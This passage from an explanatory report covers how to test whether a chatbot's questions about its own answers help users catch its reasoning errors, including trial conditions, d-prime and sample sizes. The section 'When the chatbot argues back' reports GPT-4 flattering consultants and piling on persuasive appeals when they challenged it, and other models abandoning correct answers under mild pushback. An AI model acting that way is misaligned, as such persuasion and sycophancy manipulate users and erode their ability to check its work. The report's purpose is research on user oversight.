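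The fourth version in the table comes closest to self-questioning. It reminded people of the three features they had relied on and encouraged them to compare these with the AI's reasons. This didn't help, probably because every explanation was about how the AI reached its decision. A person who asks why the AI rejected an applicant may learn that credit history counted most, and that explanation can be accurate even if the applicant would have repaid the loan.

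Builders can check their logs for this problem, which shows up as many questions about the system's reasons and few about the case itself. One remedy is to offer follow-ups that lead to independent evidence, such as the outcomes of similar loans. Another is to keep the user's first answer on the screen and ask what they have learned about the applicant since deciding, because a user who has learned only what the AI thinks has little reason to switch.

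### When the chatbot argues back

A good question can make a user doubt a chatbot's answer, but if the user then challenges the chatbot, its reply can talk them out of the doubt. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and others studied such challenges at the Boston Consulting Group. They followed 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Stackpole (2026) reports 244 consultants in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, so the 72 are presumably those who tried to check GPT-4's work.

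The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and found that GPT-4 defended its recommendation harder as the consultants pushed back. At first it added statistics supporting the same conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but didn't change its recommendation. After further challenges it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

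Walsh reports how GPT-4 replied, but not how many consultants gave in or whether they were wrong to do so. Downes (2026) points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, some of GPT-4's persistence may have been reasonable.

Other models have instead abandoned correct answers when users merely asked if they were sure. In either case, the model's reaction to a challenge is evidence about its answer only if the model reacts differently when it is wrong than when it is right. A user who doesn't know whether it does should ignore how firmly it replies and look for new evidence or reasoning in the reply.

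Suppose a chatbot gives the Equality Bill argument and asks whether Britain repealed the Bill, and the user replies that it is still law. The chatbot could praise this as a sharp observation, list five figures about pay gaps, and conclude even more firmly that no government action can work. Even if all five figures are accurate, none is about the repeal. A longer and warmer reply that leaves the original question open is the sign that the conversation has turned into persuasion.

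Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat, requesting neutral replies, and running separate models to criticise the output. Neutral wording removes some of the pressure but doesn't correct mistakes, and a critic built on the same model may make the same mistake. A developer can also require the chatbot to answer the question first, then give its source and state how the answer affects the argument. Here it would write, "No, the Bill became the Equality Act, which is still in force. My argument relied on the repeal, so it no longer supports my conclusion."

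### A good question about the wrong step

A chatbot can ask a clear, fair question about a real weakness in its answer and still leave the user with a serious mistake. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot when to give notice to leave a flat on 31 May. The contract requires two months' notice, but the chatbot says one month and recommends giving notice on 30 April. It adds that the deposit should arrive within days, because the landlord repaid the previous tenant that quickly. Below the answer it asks, "The landlord repaid one tenant quickly. Does it follow that you'll be repaid as quickly?"

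The tenant rightly decides that the conclusion doesn't follow and sets some money aside in case the deposit is late. The tenant now feels that the answer has been properly checked, gives notice on 30 April, and owes an extra month's rent. The question may have done harm by taking up attention that could have gone to the contract and by giving the tenant the satisfaction of having found the flaw.

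None of the studies here measured how much harm an off-target question does, so any claim about its size is an assumption. The nearest evidence suggests that the effect may be weak. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions reduced scrutiny mainly of the topics they covered. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, explanations from the wrong week didn't make the judges less accurate. But clarifying questions don't point to a flaw, and the judges were models, so neither result rules out distraction.

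A builder can still reduce the risk by choosing questions according to what a mistake would cost. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the claim about the deposit is wrong, at a cost of £40 in overdraft fees, and a 5% chance that the notice period is wrong, at a cost of £900 in rent. The expected costs are:

deposit: 0.50 × £40 = £20

notice period: 0.05 × £900 = £45

If a model has to question its weakest step, the question will be about the deposit, which is ten times as likely to be wrong as the notice period. Taking the consequences of an error into account would put the notice period first. The estimates can be rough, because this holds as long as the notice period has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong.

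A quick test of a chatbot's question is whether the user's reply could change the main thing they are about to do. A question about the deposit wouldn't change the date when the tenant should give notice, but "Your contract states the notice period. Is it one month?" could. If the chatbot has the contract, it should check the notice period itself and correct any error before the tenant sees the answer.

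## How to test whether the questions help users

Most experiments on questioning have tested only some of the steps that lead from a flaw to a better judgement. Danry and colleagues guaranteed that their feedback was correct, and Zheng and colleagues planted the mistakes that users had to find. To learn whether a chatbot's own questions help people catch its own mistakes, a builder has to test all the steps in one trial.

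Testing the model without users isn't enough. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public used leading language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. People with a model did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual resources.

### Collecting the chatbot's own mistakes

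The builder starts with requests like those the chatbot will receive, runs them through the model with its normal settings, and keeps every answer. Two experts then judge each answer separately. If an answer is unsound, they mark the sentence where the reasoning fails and write down why. They also record whether the conclusion is true, because an answer like the pupil's −3 can be correct but unsound. The builder should leave out any answer the experts still disagree about after discussion, and report how many were left out.

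The experts need to check the sound answers as carefully as the flawed ones, because if they miss a flaw that a user spots, the user's success will count as a false alarm. They should also finish marking before they see the model's questions, which could draw their attention to the same places as the users'.

Finding real flaws is slow, because if 5% of the chatbot's answers are unsound, the experts have to read about 2,000 answers to find 100 flaws. Many researchers plant errors instead, which is much quicker. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and describe the errors as naturalistic only in the medical study. But planted errors can make the questions look better than they are, because models often catch them more easily than their own real mistakes. A person who plants an error also tends to change one clear detail, such as a date, while a real flaw may run through several sentences.

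The share of unsound answers in a trial matters because users adapt to it. In an experiment described in Paderborn University's *AI study shows*, people trusted an AI's advice less once the advice got worse. If half of the answers in a trial are unsound, a question that only makes people suspicious will seem to help, because their suspicion will often be correct. The same question could do harm in a product that is usually right. But a trial with very few unsound answers needs a huge number of judgements. A reasonable compromise is to make 20% of the answers unsound, then check that false alarms don't rise in another group that sees unsound answers at the real rate.

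The same model then writes a question about each answer, using the prompt it will have in the product. The builder keeps every question, including the bad ones, because users will see those too.

### Five conditions

In the last section's example, a chatbot told a tenant to give one month's notice when the contract required two, and then questioned its own prediction about the deposit. A trial could present that answer in five ways:

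| Condition | What the user sees under the answer | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Nothing | How many flaws users catch unaided |
| Irrelevant question | "You are moving out on 31 May. Have you decided which day to start packing?" | What a pause achieves |
| Stated critique | "The landlord repaid one tenant quickly. It doesn't follow that you'll be repaid as quickly." | Whether telling works as well as asking |
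| Model's question | "The landlord repaid one tenant quickly. Does it follow that you'll be repaid as quickly?" | What the real system achieves |
| Expert's question | "Your contract states how much notice you must give. Does it say one month's notice?" | What a well-aimed question achieves |

Each added text is 15 words long, so a difference between conditions can't come from how much users read. The stated critique makes the same point as the model's question, so only the form differs.

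In an invented example, users catch 60% of flaws with the answer alone, 62% with an irrelevant question, 68% with the model's question and 80% with the expert's, and false alarms are equally common in every condition. The model's questions then add eight points, but simply making users pause would have added two of them. Better questions could add another 12. Most of that gap probably arises because the model's questions miss the flaw, but the expert may also word questions better. To separate these two effects, the builder can compare the model's questions with the expert's on only those answers where both address the flaw.

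The expert should also write a fair question about the weakest step of each sound answer. If only unsound answers came with the expert's questions, users would soon learn to reject every answer that had one. If the model can choose not to ask a question, researchers should add the other conditions' text to the same answers that the model questioned, so that the presence of a question is equally informative in every condition.

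A builder with enough participants could add a general warning as a sixth condition, because it is the easiest alternative to implement. The evidence that warnings work is poor. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. An instruction to question every suggestion also had hardly any influence at Paderborn.

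A computer should assign each person at random to one condition, because people who have seen pointed questions may start asking themselves similar ones, which would affect how they judge later answers without a question. Each answer should appear in every condition, so that no condition gets easier answers than another. The trial should use the chatbot's real interface and let people take as long as they like. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the reasons people miss signs of a problem.

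### What to record

For every answer, the user decides whether the reasoning is sound. These decisions give the hit rate (the share of unsound answers flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound answers flagged). A user who flags an unsound answer should also select the faulty sentence and explain what is wrong with it. Someone who doesn't know which experimental condition the user was in should grade the explanation. Otherwise, a tenant who flags the answer because of what it says about the deposit, when the error is in the notice period, will count as a success.

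The trial also has to record what the user would do next. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a person can agree with a model's argument but not follow its recommendation, or the reverse. People often accept only some parts of a longer output, such as an essay or a plan, so they suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version. The tenant's case is simpler, because researchers can ask what date the tenant would give notice.

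Time and checking behaviour help to explain the results. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance. A tenant who wonders about the notice period is sceptical. One who opens the contract has tried to verify it, and succeeds by finding the clause that requires two months. A tenant who still follows the chatbot's answer and gives notice on 30 April has relied on it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. A trial that records each stage can show which stage users fail to reach. If many open the contract but few find the clause, the chatbot should link to the clause.

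Measuring users' confidence is useful only alongside measuring their accuracy. The builder can group users' judgements by how sure they were, and check whether those who were 90% sure were right about 90% of the time. It is a bad sign if confidence rises but accuracy doesn't. Blanchard and colleagues warn that neither confidence nor satisfaction can adequately replace measuring whether people rely on the right answers.

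### Measures of reliance

Research on AI advice uses measures that compare people's decisions with the AI's recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement about which measures to use. Ten of the experiments scored only whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. A person who rejects wrong advice may have noticed the error or may have already known the answer, and this score doesn't distinguish between the two.

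Ten others also took into account people's answers before they saw the advice, using the two rates that He and colleagues reported in their loan experiment. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people who were initially wrong switched to the advice when it was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

The remaining two studies asked whether the technology's influence on people had been beneficial or harmful.

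*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that connects these rates to the accuracy of the final decisions. If people alone are right in a share p of cases and the AI is right in a share q, then:

accuracy = pq + p(1 − q) × RSR + (1 − p)q × RAIR

This assumes that people and the AI make their mistakes independently, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. If p is 60%, q is 80%, RSR is 50% and RAIR is 70%, the final decisions are right 76.4% of the time. If questions make people more suspicious, so that RSR rises to 62% and RAIR falls to 58%, accuracy falls to 74.0%. People keep more of their correct answers but decide worse overall, because the AI is right more often than they are.

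RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start, but these cases matter for self-questioning explanations. For example, a user who already believes that no law can bring about equality of opportunity will agree with the Equality Bill argument, and a good question could help that user see the gap in it. The trial's hit rate includes such successes.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice also changes the experiment, because it is a form of cognitive forcing and can by itself reduce overreliance. Twenty of the 22 studies did this, but few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot. The builder can avoid the problem by having a separate group answer without the chatbot and using that group's accuracy as p.

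The experiments in the review also differ greatly from ordinary chatbot use. Twenty of the studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most measured single encounters. A builder should therefore recruit people who would use the product, and test some of them again after a few weeks, when the questions are no longer new. Raees and Papangelis also consider measures for generative AI badly underexplored, because its output often has no fixed right answer.

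### Did users think harder?

Users can reach the right decision by luck, or think carefully and still be wrong. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, therefore argue that evaluations should examine how people reach a decision as well as the decision itself. They propose a questionnaire on which people would rate how much a system helped them, for example, to evaluate its recommendation, compare options or notice their own assumptions. Other items cover whether people feel they understand the risks of following the recommendation.

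They adapted these items from seven existing scales, mostly from education and health care. Fischer and Schraffenberger have not yet tested and reduced the items, or shown that the resulting scale is reliable and measures what it is supposed to. Fischer and colleagues didn't use the questionnaire in their interviews with spine specialists, because they were developing both at the same time.

*ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) used its own four-item self-report scale, covering deep thinking, effort, attention and strategy. People's answers to the four items were consistent with one another, but this doesn't show that people with high scores catch more errors. Self-reports can be misleading. Most of Zheng and colleagues' participants said they usually check details, but then missed the planted mistakes.

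A trial can include a few of these items as a secondary measure. It can also test whether people who report more engagement name more flaws. If they don't, the builder shouldn't use the engagement scores to choose between designs.

### Sharper or only more suspicious

Suppose that users catch 70% of unsound answers without the questions and 80% with them, while false alarms (sound answers flagged as unsound) rise from 30% to 42%. The higher catch rate alone doesn't show that users have become better at telling sound answers from unsound ones. A builder can measure this with d-prime (d′), from signal detection theory.

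The theory assumes that every answer gives the user some impression of how wrong it seems. Unsound answers seem more wrong on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The user flags an answer when the impression passes a certain threshold. Users can catch more flaws in two ways: by forming clearer impressions, which moves the two groups apart, or by lowering the threshold, which also produces more false alarms. D-prime is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

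d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate to its normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a normal score of 0, and a rate of 84% has a score of about 1. A d′ of 0 means the user can't tell the answers apart.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
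| Without questions | 70% | 30% | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.05 |
| With questions | 80% | 42% | 0.84 | −0.20 | 1.04 |

The users have become more suspicious and no more discerning. If false alarms had stayed at 30%, d′ would have risen to 1.37.

Given 100 answers, 20 of them unsound, these users catch two more unsound answers and wrongly flag almost ten more sound ones. This is worthwhile only if missing an unsound answer does about five times as much harm as a false alarm, which may be true for medicine doses but not for most requests to a chatbot.

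Ordinary accuracy mixes people's ability to distinguish cases with how cautiously they respond, according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) recommend separating the two for people who supervise AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses caused by following an AI too often or too rarely and losses caused by failing to tell one case from another.

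One example is the Bad News Game, which is meant to "inoculate" players against misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that playing it made people readier to judge tweets false, with little if any effect on their ability to tell true ones from false ones. A reanalysis of five earlier experiments, which the paper cites, reached the same conclusion. In one of those experiments, the researchers showed people three true tweets but left them out of their report, so readers couldn't see whether players wrongly judged more true tweets false after the game. Danry and colleagues' abstract has a similar omission.

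#### Perfect scores and unsure users

The formula for d′ fails when a user catches every unsound answer, because the normal score of 100% is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction. The correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and does the same for false alarms. A user who catches all four unsound answers and flags four of 16 sound ones then has a hit rate of 4.5/5 and a false-alarm rate of 4.5/17, which give a d′ of 1.91.

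People in that experiment could also answer "not sure", and those replies were left out of d′. A builder who leaves them out too should report how many there were in each condition. If the questions make users unsure about answers they would otherwise have judged correctly and confidently, users are worse off, but d′ may not change.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the builder wants to detect a rise in the hit rate from 70% to 80%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the trial's power), with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. For these two standards the normal scores are 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of judgements in each condition is:

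n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

These are judgements of unsound answers only. If 20% of the answers are unsound, each condition needs about 1,450 judgements in total. Smaller effects require far more judgements. For example, distinguishing the 62% for irrelevant questions from the 68% for the model's questions would require almost 1,000 judgements of unsound answers per condition.

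A trial that uses d′ as its main measure also needs more judgements, because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. If that rate stays at 30%, detecting the rise in d′ from 1.05 to 1.37 takes about 360 judgements of unsound answers and four times as many of sound ones.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, as they would be if 290 people judged one unsound answer each. Several judgements by one person are not independent. A careful reader will tend to catch most flaws and a hurried one will tend to miss most, so the fourth judgement from the same person is partly predictable from the first three. The builder can allow for this by multiplying the sample by:

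1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of unsound answers each person judges, and r is the correlation between judgements by the same person. If r were 1, all of a person's judgements together would provide no more information than one. If each person reads 20 answers, four of them unsound, and r is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. Each condition then needs 464 judgements instead of 290, which takes 116 people. Five conditions need 580 people, nearly twice the average of 309 in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

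The trial needs many unsound answers as well as many people. If everyone judges the same four answers, the trial can show only whether the questions help with those four. A pool of 100 unsound answers, with each person seeing a different selection, supports a much more general conclusion. The analysis should allow for differences both between answers and between people.

Five conditions also allow ten pairwise comparisons, and one of them may well look impressive by chance alone. The builder should therefore name the main comparison in advance. For a decision about deployment, it should compare d′ with the model's question to d′ with the answer alone.

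### Checking the questions themselves

Before the builder recruits users, the experts can count how many of the model's questions address a real flaw in an answer and how many appear under sound answers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model questions 70 of 100 unsound answers and 100 of 400 sound ones, and that 40 of its questions are on target. Then:

- 40% of the unsound answers have an on-target question.
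- 57% of the questions about unsound answers are on target.
- 25% of the sound answers have a question they didn't need.

Only 40 of the 170 questions, or 24%, address a real flaw. A builder who reported only the 57% would make the questions look much better. The probability that a questioned answer is unsound depends on the same counts.

The experts should also mark questions that contain a false or unsupported detail, since a question can address the right issue and still mislead. The experts can't judge whether a question reflects how the model reached its answer. Judging that requires tests such as planted hints.

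This check makes the user trial easier to interpret. If experts' questions help users but the model's don't, and few of the model's questions point to real flaws, the builder should work on making the model better at finding flaws. If the experts' questions don't help either, getting better at finding flaws won't solve the problem. The questions may appear in the wrong place, or users may be unable to look up the facts they need.

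### Results that should stop deployment

EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines effective human oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that standard, it isn't enough for users to notice the questions, like them or spend time on them. A builder should decide before the trial which results would prevent a launch, because afterwards it is easy to find some measure that improved. Any of these should be enough:

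- D-prime is no higher with the model's questions than with the answer alone, even if users catch more flaws.
- The model's questions do no better than irrelevant ones. Whatever benefit there is then comes from the pause, and the builder can provide a pause without the risk of misleading anyone.
- Users name more flaws but make worse final decisions, for example because they discard sound advice.
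- Users become more confident in the unsound answers that they accept.
- Users catch fewer serious mistakes when the question is about something else .
- In a system that questions only some answers, users catch fewer flaws in the answers without a question than they would if the chatbot never asked any.

A small trial can miss harm that the questions cause. Suppose 290 independent judgements per condition give hit rates of 70% without questions and 73% with them. The margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of four points to a gain of ten. A builder with that result should recruit more users before launching.
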